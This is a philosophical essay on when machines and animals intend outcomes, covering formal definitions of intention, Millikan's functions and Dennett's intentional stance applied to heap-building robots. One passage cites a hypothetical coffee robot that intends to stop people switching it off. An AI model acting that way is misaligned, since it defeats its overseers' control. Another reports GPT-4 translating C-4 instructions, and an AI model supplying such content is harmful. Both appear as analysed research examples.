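Something can be an agent without intending every effect of its actions. To determine which effects an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether it would still have a reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway.

They assume that the agent has probabilities for what might happen and utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each result. Suppose it does *a*, and let REF(*a*) be the alternatives with which we compare *a*. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing *a* if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions. The first is

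EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with O′ fixed as *a* would leave it),

where EU is expected utility and the maximum is over the alternatives *a*′ in REF(*a*). In words, some alternative becomes at least as good as *a* once the agent gets the O′ results regardless. The other condition is that no smaller part of O′ would do. For the agent to intend a particular value of O, it must also consider that value possible, and no other possible value may have a higher expected utility.

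The second condition is easiest to understand from an example. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't give a probability of jail, so let it be 20%, and let the bomb be certain to kill both. Planting it is worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60. In a second version, Louis gains 50 from each death, so planting is again worth 60. The value of not planting depends on which deaths would happen anyway:

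| Deaths that would happen anyway | Planting | Not planting, if he wants only Rufus dead | Not planting, if he wants both dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose Louis wants only Rufus dead. If Rufus's death were guaranteed anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, but guaranteeing only Sibella's death would still leave him with that reason. He therefore intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect. Guaranteeing both deaths would also remove his reason, but the pair isn't the smallest set of outcomes that does so.

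If he wants both dead, neither death alone is enough to stop him, because 50 is less than 60. Only both deaths together are enough, so he intends both. A simpler test that considered each death separately would imply that he intended neither.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the first version of their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was also certain to cause the outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Necessary steps also count as intended. A robot that has to get beans and stop people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee intends both steps, because it would skip either one if it were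 going to happen anyway.

Ward and colleagues' full definition also takes account of circumstances, to correct what they see as a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose a program recommends videos and scores well whenever the user keeps watching. It scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user falls asleep, since that is the best possible result. Ward and colleagues require that the agent's decision make the difference, so the program intends the user to watch only when the watching depends on its recommendation.

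All this assumes we know the agent's utilities and its beliefs about causes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome in advance. This version also has a condition that excludes unnecessary outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system acts optimally under every change and never switches policy without gaining by it, but few real systems meet these conditions.

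The answers also depend on how the model divides events into variables. In one form of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop where a man's body will stop it. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, then by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine the man surviving. That seems reasonable for people, whom we can ask, but for a robot it is unclear what would make "heap" one of its variables at all.

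### What a thing is for

It seems plainly true that hearts are for pumping blood, even though they don't have plans. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explained such purposes by history. Very roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them exist now. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping is a function. On this account, a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, so a diseased heart is still for pumping. Artefacts can get their functions from what their makers intended.

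By this account, building heaps is a function of Gauci's robots. The search kept and varied the sets of numbers that produced compact heaps, which is why the robots have the numbers they do. The Didabots' rule exists because its designers wanted robots that avoid obstacles, so the heap is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. The same is presumably true of the Creates and their boxes. Building heaps is also a function of Beckers's robots, because their makers designed them to do it.

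Suppose that, by a fluke, someone wrote the six evolved numbers into a toy that was only meant to drive about and look lively. The toy would move exactly as Gauci's robots do, but only Gauci's robots would have the function of making a heap. So when bad sensors make his robots scatter the objects, they are malfunctioning, whereas a toy that scattered them would be doing nothing wrong.

Functions can also change while the mechanism stays the same. If a teacher builds new Didabots because the old ones made good heaps, making heaps is a function of the new ones, even though they are wired the same way. So a function helps explain why a machine exists and has the parts it does, but it doesn't let us predict what the machine will do next.

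Having a function is not enough for having an intention, since hearts have a function but intend nothing. People can also intend things their ancestors never did, such as landing on the moon, or things that selection works against, such as lifelong celibacy. Millikan's theory can account for this because it gives human desires the general function of helping to bring about whatever they represent, so a particular desire can have a new aim. But that requires a state that represents the aim, and Gauci's robots have only a set of wheel speeds for each of three sensor readings.

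Fred Dretske set a stricter condition in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A jay that gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly avoids monarchs afterwards. A brain state that registers orange and black wings now makes the jay turn away, and it came to do so because of what it indicates. For Dretske, the state's meaning helps explain the jay's behavior only because the jay learned the connection itself. If evolution or an engineer had installed that connection, the meaning would explain why such animals or machines exist, but not why this one behaves as it does. Gauci's robots fail this condition because the search had finished before they moved, and they learn nothing from the heaps they build.

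It is also unclear how precisely history fixes a function. Frogs snap at small dark pellets as well as flies, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog's visual system is for detecting flies or small dark moving things. Likewise, Gauci's search might have selected for gathering objects or only for a low score in a simulator. The two did not coincide in some simulated runs, where the robots left distant objects behind.

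### A wasp and a laser

The digger wasp *Sphex* helps to show what the tests can and can't distinguish. It paralyses crickets to feed its larvae. It drags a cricket to the mouth of its burrow, leaves it there while it inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that Dean Wooldridge made famous in 1963, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in.

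The story comes from the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, but most retellings omit that he repeated the experiment with wasps from another colony. After two or three rounds, those wasps pulled the cricket in without another inspection. Fred Keijzer criticised the omission in "The Sphex Story" (2013). It is therefore a mistake to use *Sphex* as a stock example of mindless routine, although the wasps that kept repeating the inspection remain a good example.

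Scott Alexander's "The Blue-Minimizing Robot", published on LessWrong in 2011, describes an imaginary robot that moves forward, sweeps the area with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. Alexander concludes that the robot carries out a behaviour and isn't minimising anything, though someone watching would probably think its goal is to rid the world of blue things. If it meets a hologram of a blue object, it shoots the hologram, with no effect, and leaves the projector alone. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, it starts shooting yellow things.

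The table gives my reading of each case. The outcome in the first two cases is a heap. In the wasp's case it is a burrow that the wasp knows to be safe, and in the last case it is less blue in the world.

| Test | Didabots | Gauci's robots | *Sphex* | Blue-minimizing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can say why it acts (Anscombe) | No | No | No | No |
| Belief and desire cause the act (Davidson) | No sign of either | No sign of either | Disputed | No sign of either |
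| Plans, and checks for success (Bratman) | No | No | Retrieves the cricket, but no sign of a plan | No |
| Adapts if its actions have other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only together with the search | Not clearly tested | Only together with its designers |
| Changes course if the outcome is guaranteed (Ward and colleagues) | No | No | Some wasps | No |
| Has the outcome as its function (Millikan) | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on its designers |

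The wasps differ on the guarantee test. An inspection has just shown that the burrow is safe, but the stubborn wasps inspect it again anyway. By this test, they don't inspect in order to know that the burrow is safe, though that may well be why inspecting evolved. The flexible wasps behave as one would expect if they inspected for that purpose.

Two rows of the table depend on what the blue-minimizing robot's designers wanted. Alexander suggests it might be a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye. In that case its function is to kill cancer cells, and its designers would have changed the program if the dye had been green. Reducing blue would then be neither its intention nor its purpose.

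The Didabots don't qualify as intending the heap, even if we count their designers as part of the system. The designers would have changed the wiring if turning away from obstacles had led to more collisions, but they would have had no reason to change anything if it had produced no heaps.

### Too strict for animals, too lax for valves

If a cat can intend to catch a bird, some of these tests are too demanding. Cats can't give reasons, and they probably don't rule out options that conflict with their existing plans. Davidson went further and argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs, which would leave animals and infants with no intentions. One can accept that conclusion, but many philosophers would rather treat human planning as a special case of something more widespread.

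Psychologists can test whether behaviour is goal-directed without using language. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which selects actions by their outcomes, from habits, which are fairly insensitive to how much the outcome is worth. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the pellets disgusting to the rats by following them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. No pellets came out during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they now felt about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing,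 so the same movement can evidently begin as a means to an end and become a habit.

This is good evidence that rats have something like belief and desire in Davidson's sense, but not that they have plans in Bratman's sense. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a Didabot intends its heaps, because we can't make heaps less attractive to the robot.

The behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness. They acknowledge that it covers "a very broad range of systems", and how broad depends on what counts as a change of policy. The float valve in a toilet cistern lets in water until the tank is full, and it stays shut if someone fills the tank by hand. If that counts as a change of policy, the valve intends the tank to be full. A Didabot would also pass, but for a different outcome from the one the onlooker had in mind. It no longer turns if the cube beside it is removed,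 so it would intend to avoid obstacles but not intend the heap.

One could reply that the valve has a single policy, "open when the float is low", and that filling the tank only changes what the valve responds to. Kenton and colleagues treat fixed devices this way. If someone connects the valve to a drain, so that opening it lowers the water, the valve will stay open and empty the tank.

But this stricter reading also excludes systems that look much more purposeful. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers trained a program on that version and then moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end of the level. A program trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second program intended to get the coin,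 which seems a sensible way to describe the difference. Yet both programs' policies were fixed after training, so neither is likely to be an agent on its own under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Fixing an outcome can also change other things. In one of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance, or that naming it shifted the balance from being helpful to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the sentence that guaranteed the outcome also introduced the word "C-4".

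Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this by starting from the agent's own probabilities and utilities, but someone has to supply them. We could give the float valve a utility of 1 for a full tank and 0 for anything else, and the definition would imply that it intends to fill the tank. We could equally assign utility to the valve's movements for their own sake, and the definition would then imply that it intends nothing about the water. The definition identifies which effects an agent intends once we know what it wants and believes, but it can't be used to determine whether the valve wants anything.

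## Dennett's intentional stance and what it says about simple machines

Daniel Dennett approached questions such as whether a float valve wants a full tank by asking whether treating the valve as something with wants helps an observer predict what it will do. He developed this approach over twenty years, from a 1971 paper on chess computers, through the book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), to a 1991 paper on what makes a pattern real. It can also be used to test what the onlooker said about the robot and the cubes.

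### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In principle, the player could take the physical stance, which means working out what the machine will print from the physical state of every component and the laws of physics. Nobody plays chess this way because there are far too many variables. The physical stance is mostly useful when something has broken. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that a flooded computer won't reply.

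In the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that each part does its job. A player who had the program could work out the next move by following its instructions. We take this stance towards most everyday machines. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.

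By 1971, the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could still work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It is riskier than the design stance, because it assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good, but it is much quicker. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so even a player who can't identify the best one can rule out most of the others.

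Taking one stance doesn't rule out the others. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent when playing against it, as a program when rewriting its code, and as a physical device when repairing its wiring.

### Working out what a rational agent would do

*True Believers* describes how to predict a thing's behavior using the intentional stance. First, we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Finally, we work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do, and predict that the thing will do that.

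To decide what the agent ought to believe, we attribute to it the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. If a man stood watching while someone loaded a gun, we assume he knows it is loaded unless we hear an extraordinary explanation of why he doesn't. False beliefs need an explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, a woman may think a closed shop is open because a friend told her so and she rightly considers him reliable. For desires, we start with things like survival, food and comfort, then add whatever the agent believes will help it get them.

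If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about its training or its brain. Such predictions are usually coarse. We can be confident that a politician will side with the unions in a speech but have no idea of the exact words.

Dennett also describes a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. He is arguing against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws of behaviour that didn't mention beliefs or desires. If the bar were moved an inch further away, a mouse whose training had simply tied a signal to a set of bodily movements would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Someone who thinks the mouse wants food, and that it believes pressing the bar will produce food, expects a fifth step. Dennett offers this as a thought experiment and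 reports no trial, but one would be easy to run, and we can do something similar with a robot.

Predictions made from the intentional stance depend on the assumption of rationality. If a mouse might know where the cat is and know to keep away from cats, but fail to put the two together, we couldn't predict where it would go. Yet Dennett never defined rationality. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) quotes his answer in *The Intentional Stance* to the question of what it is: "I don't say." Datteri also argues that people can attribute a mind to a machine without thinking it rational. A pedestrian may believe that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting anyone and still doubt that it will act rationally on that desire. The pedestrian has then attributed a desire to the car without taking Dennett's stance, and still can't predict whether it is safe to cross.

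The intentional stance can't explain where intelligence comes from because it assumes rationality. Dennett compares this assumption to a loan. A theorist who calls something in the brain a "message" assumes a reader clever enough to understand it, and will eventually have to explain that reader without assuming any cleverness. For the same reason, a successful prediction doesn't support any particular account of what is inside the system. If I ask a thousand mathematicians what seven times five is, I can safely bet that more than nine hundred will say thirty-five, but winning the bet would teach me nothing about how they multiply.

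### How little a thermostat believes

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on some unlikely things. Dennett advises people in places with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

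If lightning can have wants, it seems that anything can. Dennett's example is a lectern in an Oxford lecture hall. Suppose we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it should stay where it is, and it does. But we already knew it would, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance is worth taking only if it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get another way.

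We can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and we will correctly predict when the boiler goes off. But an engineer can predict this just as well from the mechanism. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why such talk adds little here but more for an animal. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that it wants food groups these occasions together, while no chemical account covers just those occasions. A thermostat does the same thing every time for the same mechanical reason, so a description of the mechanism already covers every occasion.

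We should also attribute no more content to a machine's beliefs than we need to predict its behavior. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Dennett therefore credits it only with the beliefs that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F.

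Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating, and harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything else. Eventually it is reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett thinks there is no particular point on this scale where real representation begins, and that people are much further along it.

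### The Martian who could do without beliefs

The word "feasibly" leaves the view open to an objection from Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians clever enough to predict everything we do from physics alone. They would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on whether someone finds the stance useful, we would seem to have beliefs relative to each other but not relative to the Martians.

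Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

Dennett then has a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the paths of an enormous number of things, including another car that would have hit the husband's if he hadn't slowed down at a crossing five miles away.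 The human's ability to predict this from one phone call must seem like magic to the Martian.

### What makes a pattern real

In the stockbroker example, Dennett relies on the idea of a real pattern without saying what makes one real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes the answer from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete listing, even if nobody ever finds that description.

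The main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also added random noise, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst.

A complete listing takes one bit for each dot, or 900 bits. But if the person at the other end already knows about the bars, we only have to say which dots depart from them. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the smallest average cost per dot is

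H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This formula comes from information theory. Dennett gives the noise levels but not the costs, which work out as follows:

| Noise | Bits per dot | Bits for 900 dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 422 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 |
| 33% | 0.91 | 823 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits. With 10% noise, we still save more than half the bits. With 25%, we save less than a fifth, although the bars are easy to see. With 50%, a dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so the bars don't help us predict the dots, and mentioning them only makes the description longer. By Dennett's criterion, this last picture contains no bars, even though the same program printed it.

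The length of a description also depends on how we encode it. Dennett's sample description lists the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88" and so on), and it takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. With 1% noise, there are about nine exceptions, so the list takes only 90 bits. With 10% noise, there are about ninety, and the list is as long as the complete listing. A better code would need less than half as many bits. So a pattern can be real even if the obvious way of describing it is no shorter than the complete listing.

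Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to connect the behaviour of simple dots to minds. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off, each with eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. These rules are the complete physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies them carefully will predict every cell correctly.

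But people who watch the game soon start talking about groups of cells. A "glider" is a shape of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. We can predict what gliders and eaters will do without working out every cell, although stray debris may make the prediction wrong. In principle, we could even build a general-purpose computer out of such shapes. One design that includes such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, and with cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

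Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. A viewer who doesn't know this would see only flickering dots. But one who knows about the game, and has worked out which shapes stand for which moves, can look for White's best move and predict the shapes that will appear next. Although the screen contains only cells following Conway's rule, the chess description lets the viewer make this prediction without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

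### How real are the beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about how real Dennett takes beliefs to be, and different passages support different answers.

In the earliest paper, beliefs and desires sound like useful fictions. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he writes that the definition doesn't require the system to really have them. Our predictions would be the same if we called them "Intentional whatnots" instead. Datteri reads Dennett this way and quotes a 1978 description of these states as "idealised fictions".

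*True Believers* makes the much bolder claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to believing than that. Read on its own, this claim amounts to full interpretationism. If it is right, someone who agrees that the strategy works that well on a chess computer but doubts that the computer *really* believes anything has misunderstood what belief is.

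But in the same paper Dennett calls it a mistake to choose between interpretationism and realism. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, although we can discern it only by taking the intentional stance, and he discourages the idea that a thing's beliefs depend on who is observing it. We can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. Dennett calls this a milder sort of realism, and *Real Patterns* develops it. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physics uses all the time even though we can't find them by taking an object apart. This puts him between Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs must correspond to structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who in Dennett's account held that the pattern exists only for the observer.

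Mild realism has an awkward consequence. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both predict her well over the years. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Dennett doesn't think this shows that Brown understood her better. Jones can put the failure down to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster, and there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs. I find this hard to accept of something as serious as suicide, where it seems obvious that Brown understood her better. Dennett grants that a close look at her last few seconds would favour Brown, but says that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance.

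Late in the paper, Dennett considers whether his view is a kind of realism but declines to choose a label. Millhouse (2021) considers the question still open and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. A program that translated the motion of molecules in a brick wall into a game of chess would presumably have to be about as long as the game itself.

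Critics such as Ned Block and John Searle argue that no amount of successful prediction is enough for a mind. We leave that dispute aside for now and ask whether the predictions succeed with the robots.

### Does the robot want a heap?

A Didabot has no internal representation of a heap, but for Dennett this doesn't settle whether it intends to make one. He recommends first finding out whether the intentional stance predicts a thing's behavior, and only then interpreting its internal states as representations. We can try the stance on the Didabot by supposing that it is rational and wants the cubes in a heap.

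A robot that wants a heap should stop once the heap is finished, or at least leave it alone. The avoidance rule doesn't refer to a finished heap, so we would expect a robot following it to keep driving and sometimes knock things loose. Beckers's robots, whose rules are much like the Didabots', did keep removing pucks and bringing them back. They may not have known they had finished, since we should attribute to a system only the beliefs that its experience has made available. But an agent that wants a heap and doesn't know whether it has one should try to find out, and these robots never do.

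A robot that wants heaps should fetch a stray cube lying against the wall, and should try another angle if the first attempt fails. We would expect the avoidance rule to make the robot turn away when the wall sets off its sensors, leaving the cube behind. Cubes did pile up along the walls in the Didabot experiment, as boxes did with the simplest iRobot Creates. Some later Creates hit the boxes at the corners and twisted them loose, as a robot that wanted a heap in the middle might. But they did so because the researchers had programmed them to follow the wall, not because they had tried something else and failed.

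Moving a Didabot's sensors to the front is the best test of whether it wants heaps, and it resembles the test with the mouse and the bar. The robot can now detect the cubes it used to run into. If it wanted heaps, it should do better, since it has more information about where the cubes are. If it is only following the avoidance rule, it should turn away from these cubes too and stop making heaps, which is what happens. Unlike the mouse, which would take a fifth step, the robot just does what its wiring makes it do.

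We could keep the attribution by adding more beliefs and desires. Perhaps the robot wants heaps but is afraid of any cube it can see. This would fit what happened, but it restates the avoidance rule as a fear, which is the same method we used to make the lectern rational. We could also say that the robot wants heaps and is very stupid, but then we have given up the assumption of rationality and can no longer use the wish to predict what the robot will do.

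The onlooker correctly expects the robots to build new heaps if a child kicks the old ones apart. The heap is also a real pattern, in that it lets us describe the pucks' positions in fewer bits. Beckers's arena had room for about 3,800 pucks side by side, so it takes 12 bits to say roughly where one puck is and 972 bits for all 81. If we know the pucks are in one tight cluster, we can use 12 bits to locate the cluster and 7 bits to place each puck within it, for a total of 579. Adding that the robots wanted the pucks there doesn't shorten the description any further. Attributing a wish to the robots would add something only if they changed their methods to suit the goal, and in the three cases above they don't.

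It is much better to say instead that the robot wants to avoid obstacles, which fits all three cases. But even "obstacle" is probably too specific, because the sensors respond in the same way to a cube, a wall and another robot. At most, we need to say that the robot believes there is something on its left and wants it not to be there. We could also just say that it turns right when something stimulates its left sensor, which is shorter and predicts the same turns. As with the thermostat, someone who has never seen the wiring may find it useful to talk about what the robot wants, but an engineer doesn't need to.

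The intentional stance wouldn't have helped predict the heaps, although predicting them from the rule may not always be feasible either. Holland and Melhuish wrote the rules for their robots and were still surprised by what the robots did with the Frisbees. That difficulty might seem to meet Dennett's condition for taking the stance, but nothing about the robots showed in advance which wish to attribute to them. The practical way to find out what they would do was to run them and watch. After fifteen hours, someone could say the robots had wanted a tight cluster all along, but the cluster had already formed by then.

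The design stance works better for the robots that Gauci and colleagues built than for the Didabots. Someone who knows what the search selected for can predict that Gauci's robots will gather objects, even without knowing the six wheel speeds. Like a prediction about the alarm clock, this one fails when a part such as a sensor goes wrong. But knowing what the Didabots are for wouldn't lead anyone to expect heaps.

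### What the onlooker may have meant

An onlooker who says that a robot believes something may not mean it literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, distinguishes several things people may mean by such remarks. Suppose John says that NAO, a small humanoid robot, believes that something is an apple. John may be a realist who thinks the robot has that belief. If he is an engineer, he may mean only that the robot's object detector has output "apple" and not "banana". On this reading, which Datteri calls reductionism, a fact about the machine makes the remark reasonable, but that fact is not a mental one. John may also be pretending with a child that the robot is a friend, in which case he means only that it believes this in their story.

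An instrumentalist, by contrast, attributes beliefs as a tool. John may have no view on whether NAO has a mind but decide to suppose that it has beliefs, because that helps him predict its behavior. Datteri compares this to accepting a premise for the sake of a proof, which people can do without believing the premise.

Researchers who study how people interact with robots often say that one can attribute a belief to a robot without taking a position on whether the belief is real. Datteri thinks this is confused, because attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. On this view, an instrumentalist talks about the robot's beliefs but doesn't attribute any. The dispute is partly about the word "attribute", but it matters in practice because someone who ticks "the robot believes this is an apple" on a questionnaire may or may not think the robot really has that belief.

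In a pilot study with 66 participants, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, found that people were more inclined to deny that today's robots have minds than to deny that robots could have them in principle. The way someone describes a robot may also influence people's answers. To study this, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a simulation in which the robot's behaviour stays the same while a language model describes the robot in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms.

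People also explain machines in a way that falls between describing their wiring and attributing wishes to them. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, imagine a smart speaker that plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna" when John asks for Rihanna's "Umbrella". John might say that the speaker thought he wanted Dylan. He might also suppose that one part of the system turns speech into text, another searches for the song, and one of them went wrong. The second explanation involves representations but no beliefs or desires. Larghi and Datteri (2024), in *Mentalistic stances towards robots*, report explanations of this kind from children who worked with simple robots like Braitenberg's vehicles. For a Didabot, "It registered something on its left" would be such an explanation, and probably a sufficient one.

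The onlooker's remark about the robot and the cubes is true if it means only what Datteri's engineer would mean, that the robot moves in ways that bring the cubes together. It is a poor tool for prediction, because anyone who relies on it will wrongly predict what the robot does once the heap is finished or a sensor is moved. Taken literally, the remark gets no support from even the boldest reading of Dennett, because the robot doesn't behave like something that wants a heap.

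## Whether being predictable as a believer is enough to be one

The Didabots fail Dennett's test, since anyone who assumes that they want a heap will soon predict them wrongly. A machine that passed the test completely would do what a sensible, well-informed person would do in every situation, and the only practical way to predict it would be to work out what it ought to believe and want. Interpretationists hold that such a machine really would believe and want those things. Their opponents think it might not, and they argue this by describing imaginary, very unusual machines.

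### The argument in three premises

Dennett's view amounts to roughly this argument about a given system:

1. The intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in a wide range of situations, and no other practicable method does as well.
2. If the stance works that well on a system, some set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than any other set.
3. A system really has whatever beliefs and desires are in the set that predicts it best.

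Therefore, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

We can test premise 1 by observing the system's behaviour, but no such observation could refute premise 3, because it is a claim about what belief is.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examines a stronger view, on which someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to them. The interpreter makes no mistakes, never gets tired, and can study films of the person from every angle, but starts out knowing nothing about the person's mind. Byrne argues that she would miss some beliefs. A walker may notice a rabbit in the grass, give no sign of it, and soon forget it. The three premises are compatible with this, because on them being predictable as a believer is enough for belief but not required for it.

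Another of Byrne's examples does affect them. A man looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe the cup is there. But he may think it is an illusion meant to fool him, and be playing along to hide his suspicion. He behaves the same way in both cases, so the interpreter also needs to know what he would have done in other circumstances. Premise 1 therefore has to cover what a system would do as well as what it does. Interpretationists can accept this, and the critics who attack premise 3 usually grant it.

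### Thermometers that believe in the temperature

If being predictable is enough for belief, many things may have beliefs. We could correctly predict what a thermometer shows by saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell the truth. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) acknowledge that some versions of interpretationism might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires.

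Dennett can answer as he does about the lectern. We can predict the thermometer just as well by knowing that its liquid expands when it gets warmer, so the thermometer doesn't satisfy premise 1.

Dennett sees only a difference of degree between a thermostat and a person, with many hard cases in between, so he thinks we could never finish separating the systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely useful to treat as believers. This won't satisfy someone who finds it absurd that a thermostat has even a tiny amount of belief. But the absurdity shows only that premise 1 needs a high standard, not that a system could meet a high standard and still lack beliefs.

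### When two interpretations fit equally well

A man in a bar once called a biologist, a colleague of Dennett's, to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Did he believe rabbits were birds? He had apparently bet on it, but he presumably knew that rabbits have fur and don't lay eggs. We could say he had a strange belief about rabbits, a confused idea of what a bird is, or a habit of betting without thinking.

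More evidence would probably settle his case. Premise 2 faces a problem only if two interpretations could remain equally good given all the evidence, as Dennett thinks Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella might. People who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs may provide real examples. Dennett adds that such a tie would be an objective fact.

He expects that two radically different interpretations will very rarely fit a person's behaviour equally well, and explains why with an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short message in cipher may have several unrelated solutions that all make sense, but a longer message is less likely to have more than one. In this analogy, a thermostat's behaviour corresponds to a very short message and a person's to a very long one.

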